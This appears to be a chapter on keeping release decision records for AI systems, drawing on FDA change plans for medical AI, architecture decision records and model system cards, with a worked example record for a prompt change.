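This is a non-inferiority test, like the one for replacing a model with a cheaper one. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is three percentage points and retraining cuts false alarms by a third. On 400 test episodes, sensitivity falls by one point, with a 95 percent interval from −3.2 to +1.2. The new version fails the criterion because the interval extends below −3. Under FDA's recommended protocol, the maker records the failure and doesn't make the change, even if fewer false alarms would have helped patients.

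The maker may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file might qualify. A sample that was too small probably wouldn't, because the protocol should cover how the maker chooses the sample size. In that case, the maker would have to ask FDA to authorise a revised plan.

A good result can also fall outside the plan. In FDA's example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no test for it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes a planned change but determines the right answers by a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application. A team that replaced its LLM judge halfway through a comparison would have the same problem.

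A device can become illegal to sell if its maker departs from the plan for changing it. But the maker runs the tests and decides whether each change passed, and FDA doesn't intend to review those changes again when the maker next applies. The maker has to keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, so an inspector who later doubted a change would depend heavily on that record.

### The ordinary software record

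Software teams already had a much shorter kind of record. Michael Nygard (2011), in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, proposed writing a page or two for each important choice about how a program is built. An *architecture decision record* has a title and four parts:

- *Context:* the facts and pressures behind the choice.
- *Decision:* what the team will do.
- *Status:* whether the decision is proposed, accepted or replaced by a later one.
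- *Consequences:* all the results the team expects, including the bad ones.

The team numbers the records and stores them with the code. When it reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

Nygard worried about people who join a project later. If they find a choice they don't understand, they can leave it alone, or change it and risk breaking something. The developer at the insurer did the latter by deleting the line about logging. With a short record attached to that line, the developer could have known that other safeguards didn't catch customers' details in free text.

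Nygard's format works well for choosing a database, but it has no particular place for the test results an AI release depends on, and it doesn't require the team to set its criteria before seeing them. A medical plan covers both, but writing one for every prompt edit is too much work. An AI team can keep Nygard's short format and add the parts of the medical plan that let someone check the decision.

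### The fields an AI release record needs

| Field | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the prompt, model, settings, documents, test suite and judge | To rerun the comparison, or to see why it can't be rerun |
| Criteria and the date the team set them | To check that the team didn't choose them to fit the results |
| Results for each slice, with lost and gained cases and a measure of uncertainty | To see what the total hides, and whether chance could explain it |
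| Known losses and gaps in the tests | To tell an accepted loss from one that nobody noticed |
| Exceptions, each with a reason and an end date | To find every criterion that the team set aside |
| The decision, its reasons and the person who made it | To know whom to ask |
| Conditions for rollback | To act quickly without reopening the argument |

Exact versions are especially important. FDA's January 2026 letter clearing a heart device from AliveCor identified the authorised plan by title and revision number, "Rev. 3" (FDA, 2026). If the maker later produced a fourth revision with easier criteria, anyone could see that FDA hadn't authorised it. A test suite and a judge's instructions need version numbers for the same reason.

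Software can fill in the versions and results automatically. People then have to write only the criteria, the reasons and any exceptions, so they are more likely to write them carefully.

### A completed record

Here is a record for the full improved prompt that Commey tested on Qwen 2.5. The test results are Commey's, but the company, its people, the dates and the rules are invented. The company uses the model to read invoices, answer questions from documents and follow formatting instructions.

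| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 14, accepted March 5. Replaces no. 9 for extraction only. |
| Versions | Baseline prompt A, candidate prompt D. Qwen 2.5 7B, quantized, temperature 0. Suite version 2 (90 cases), code checks version 2, no LLM judge. |
| Criteria, set March 2 | The total must at least equal the baseline's. No task may fall by more than five percentage points. |
| Extraction, run March 4 | 4 to 30 of 30. 26 gained, none lost, p below 0.000001. |
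| Document answers, run March 4 | 26 to 16 of 30. 10–14 lost, 0–4 gained, p between 0.002 and 0.03. |
| Instructions, run March 4 | 20 to 19 of 30. Too few cases to rule out a real loss. |
| Known gaps | The checks confirm that an invoice's fields are present, not that the amounts are right. Nobody has audited whether citations support the answers. |
| Decision | Reject prompt D as a general replacement. Use it for extraction, where requests arrive through a separate upload form. Keep prompt A for the other two tasks. |
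| Exception | The criteria assumed one prompt for all tasks. We split the release after seeing the results. Ends June 5 unless prompt D passes at least 95 of 100 new invoices. |
| Decided by | Ruth Hale, head of product. |
| Rollback | Return to prompt A if a weekly check of 100 invoices finds more than three with a wrong amount. |
| Consequences | We maintain two prompts. A document question sent to the wrong one would get a worse answer, so we count such errors daily. |

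The ranges for document answers are there because Commey published only totals. A real team would have the exact counts.

The prompt met the first criterion but failed the second because it did worse on documents. Splitting the release would give the company the gain on invoices without the loss on documents, but it changes the plan after the results are known. The risk is small here, because 26 gains without a loss are almost impossible by chance. The record still lists the split as an exception and requires testing on new invoices, because even 30 passes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 percent.

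The rollback rule covers wrong amounts but not badly formatted replies. Prompt A passed only four of the 30 extraction cases, so returning to it would make formatting worse. Rollback helps only with problems the old version didn't have, and a team that writes the rule before release has time to notice this.

### System cards as public records

Developers of the largest models publish something similar in their system cards. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports the 6.6-point fall in acceptable replies about self-harm and cites the company's online experiments as grounds for launching the model anyway.

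That covers several fields of a good record, including the known loss and the reason for accepting it. A reader would also want to know how large a drop would have stopped the launch, who accepted this one, and what finding would lead OpenAI to withdraw the model. The alignment tests required for internal use, described in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, come closer to a criterion set in advance.

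If GPT-5.6 had been regulated as medical AI, under an authorised plan that limited the fall to five points, its maker couldn't have overruled the failed test with a second experiment that the plan didn't mention. OpenAI was free to do that, and it may have been right, but a release test does little to constrain a company that can always find another measure after failing it. OpenAI could keep some flexibility by deciding in advance which online results would outweigh a bad simulation result, and how many conversations they would need to include.

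### Can records become paperwork?

The main objection to release decision records is that people will decide first and fill in the form afterwards. A manager who already wants to launch can find a reason to, and a tidy record may make a bad decision look careful. Longer forms make this worse because busy people copy the text from the previous release.

Recording the criteria, with a date, before the results come in makes this harder. If the team stores them in the same version-control system as its code, later edits leave a trace. An outside copy is stronger evidence, and FDA holds a copy of every plan it authorises. An engineer can still run the tests privately before proposing the criteria. A date also doesn't help if the criteria are too easy, like Maiorano's 80 percent target for an assistant that averaged 97.9 percent. The record should therefore include the baseline's score at the time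 the team set the threshold, so a reader can compare the two.

Recording exceptions lets a team count them. If a team waived a criterion in 18 of its 40 releases in a year, either its thresholds are wrong or its gate isn't stopping much. Nobody would learn this from reading the 18 explanations separately if each sounded sensible. Naming the person responsible for each exception also gives that person a reason to think twice, but it can backfire if they are a junior employee who had no real power to refuse.

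The team should also keep records of the candidates it rejected, as FDA recommends for failed changes to medical AI. A folder containing only approvals is a warning sign. Readers also can't tell from it how many candidates the team tried on the same cases, which affects how far they should trust the winner's score.

Later review is probably the most effective protection, because it compares the record with what happened. Three months after a release, someone who didn't make the decision can check whether the expected gain appeared, whether users suffered losses that nobody had listed, and whether the team followed its rollback rule. If the reasons given for exceptions keep turning out to be wrong, the team should grant fewer exceptions.

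### Do records lead to better decisions?

None of the companies whose releases are described in earlier sections has compared decisions made with and without decision records, so the case for keeping them rests mainly on reasoning and on failures that a record might have prevented. The closest evidence comes from medical research, where scientists began registering a trial's main outcome before running the trial.

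*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their outcomes, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. One plausible explanation is that researchers could no longer choose whichever outcome looked best. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

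Registering criteria in advance also doesn't ensure that researchers follow them. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their prespecified outcomes. In 58 of them, the published article left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change. The journals published these articles even though the researchers had dated criteria on file. An AI team that dates its criteria therefore also needs someone to compare them with the final decision.
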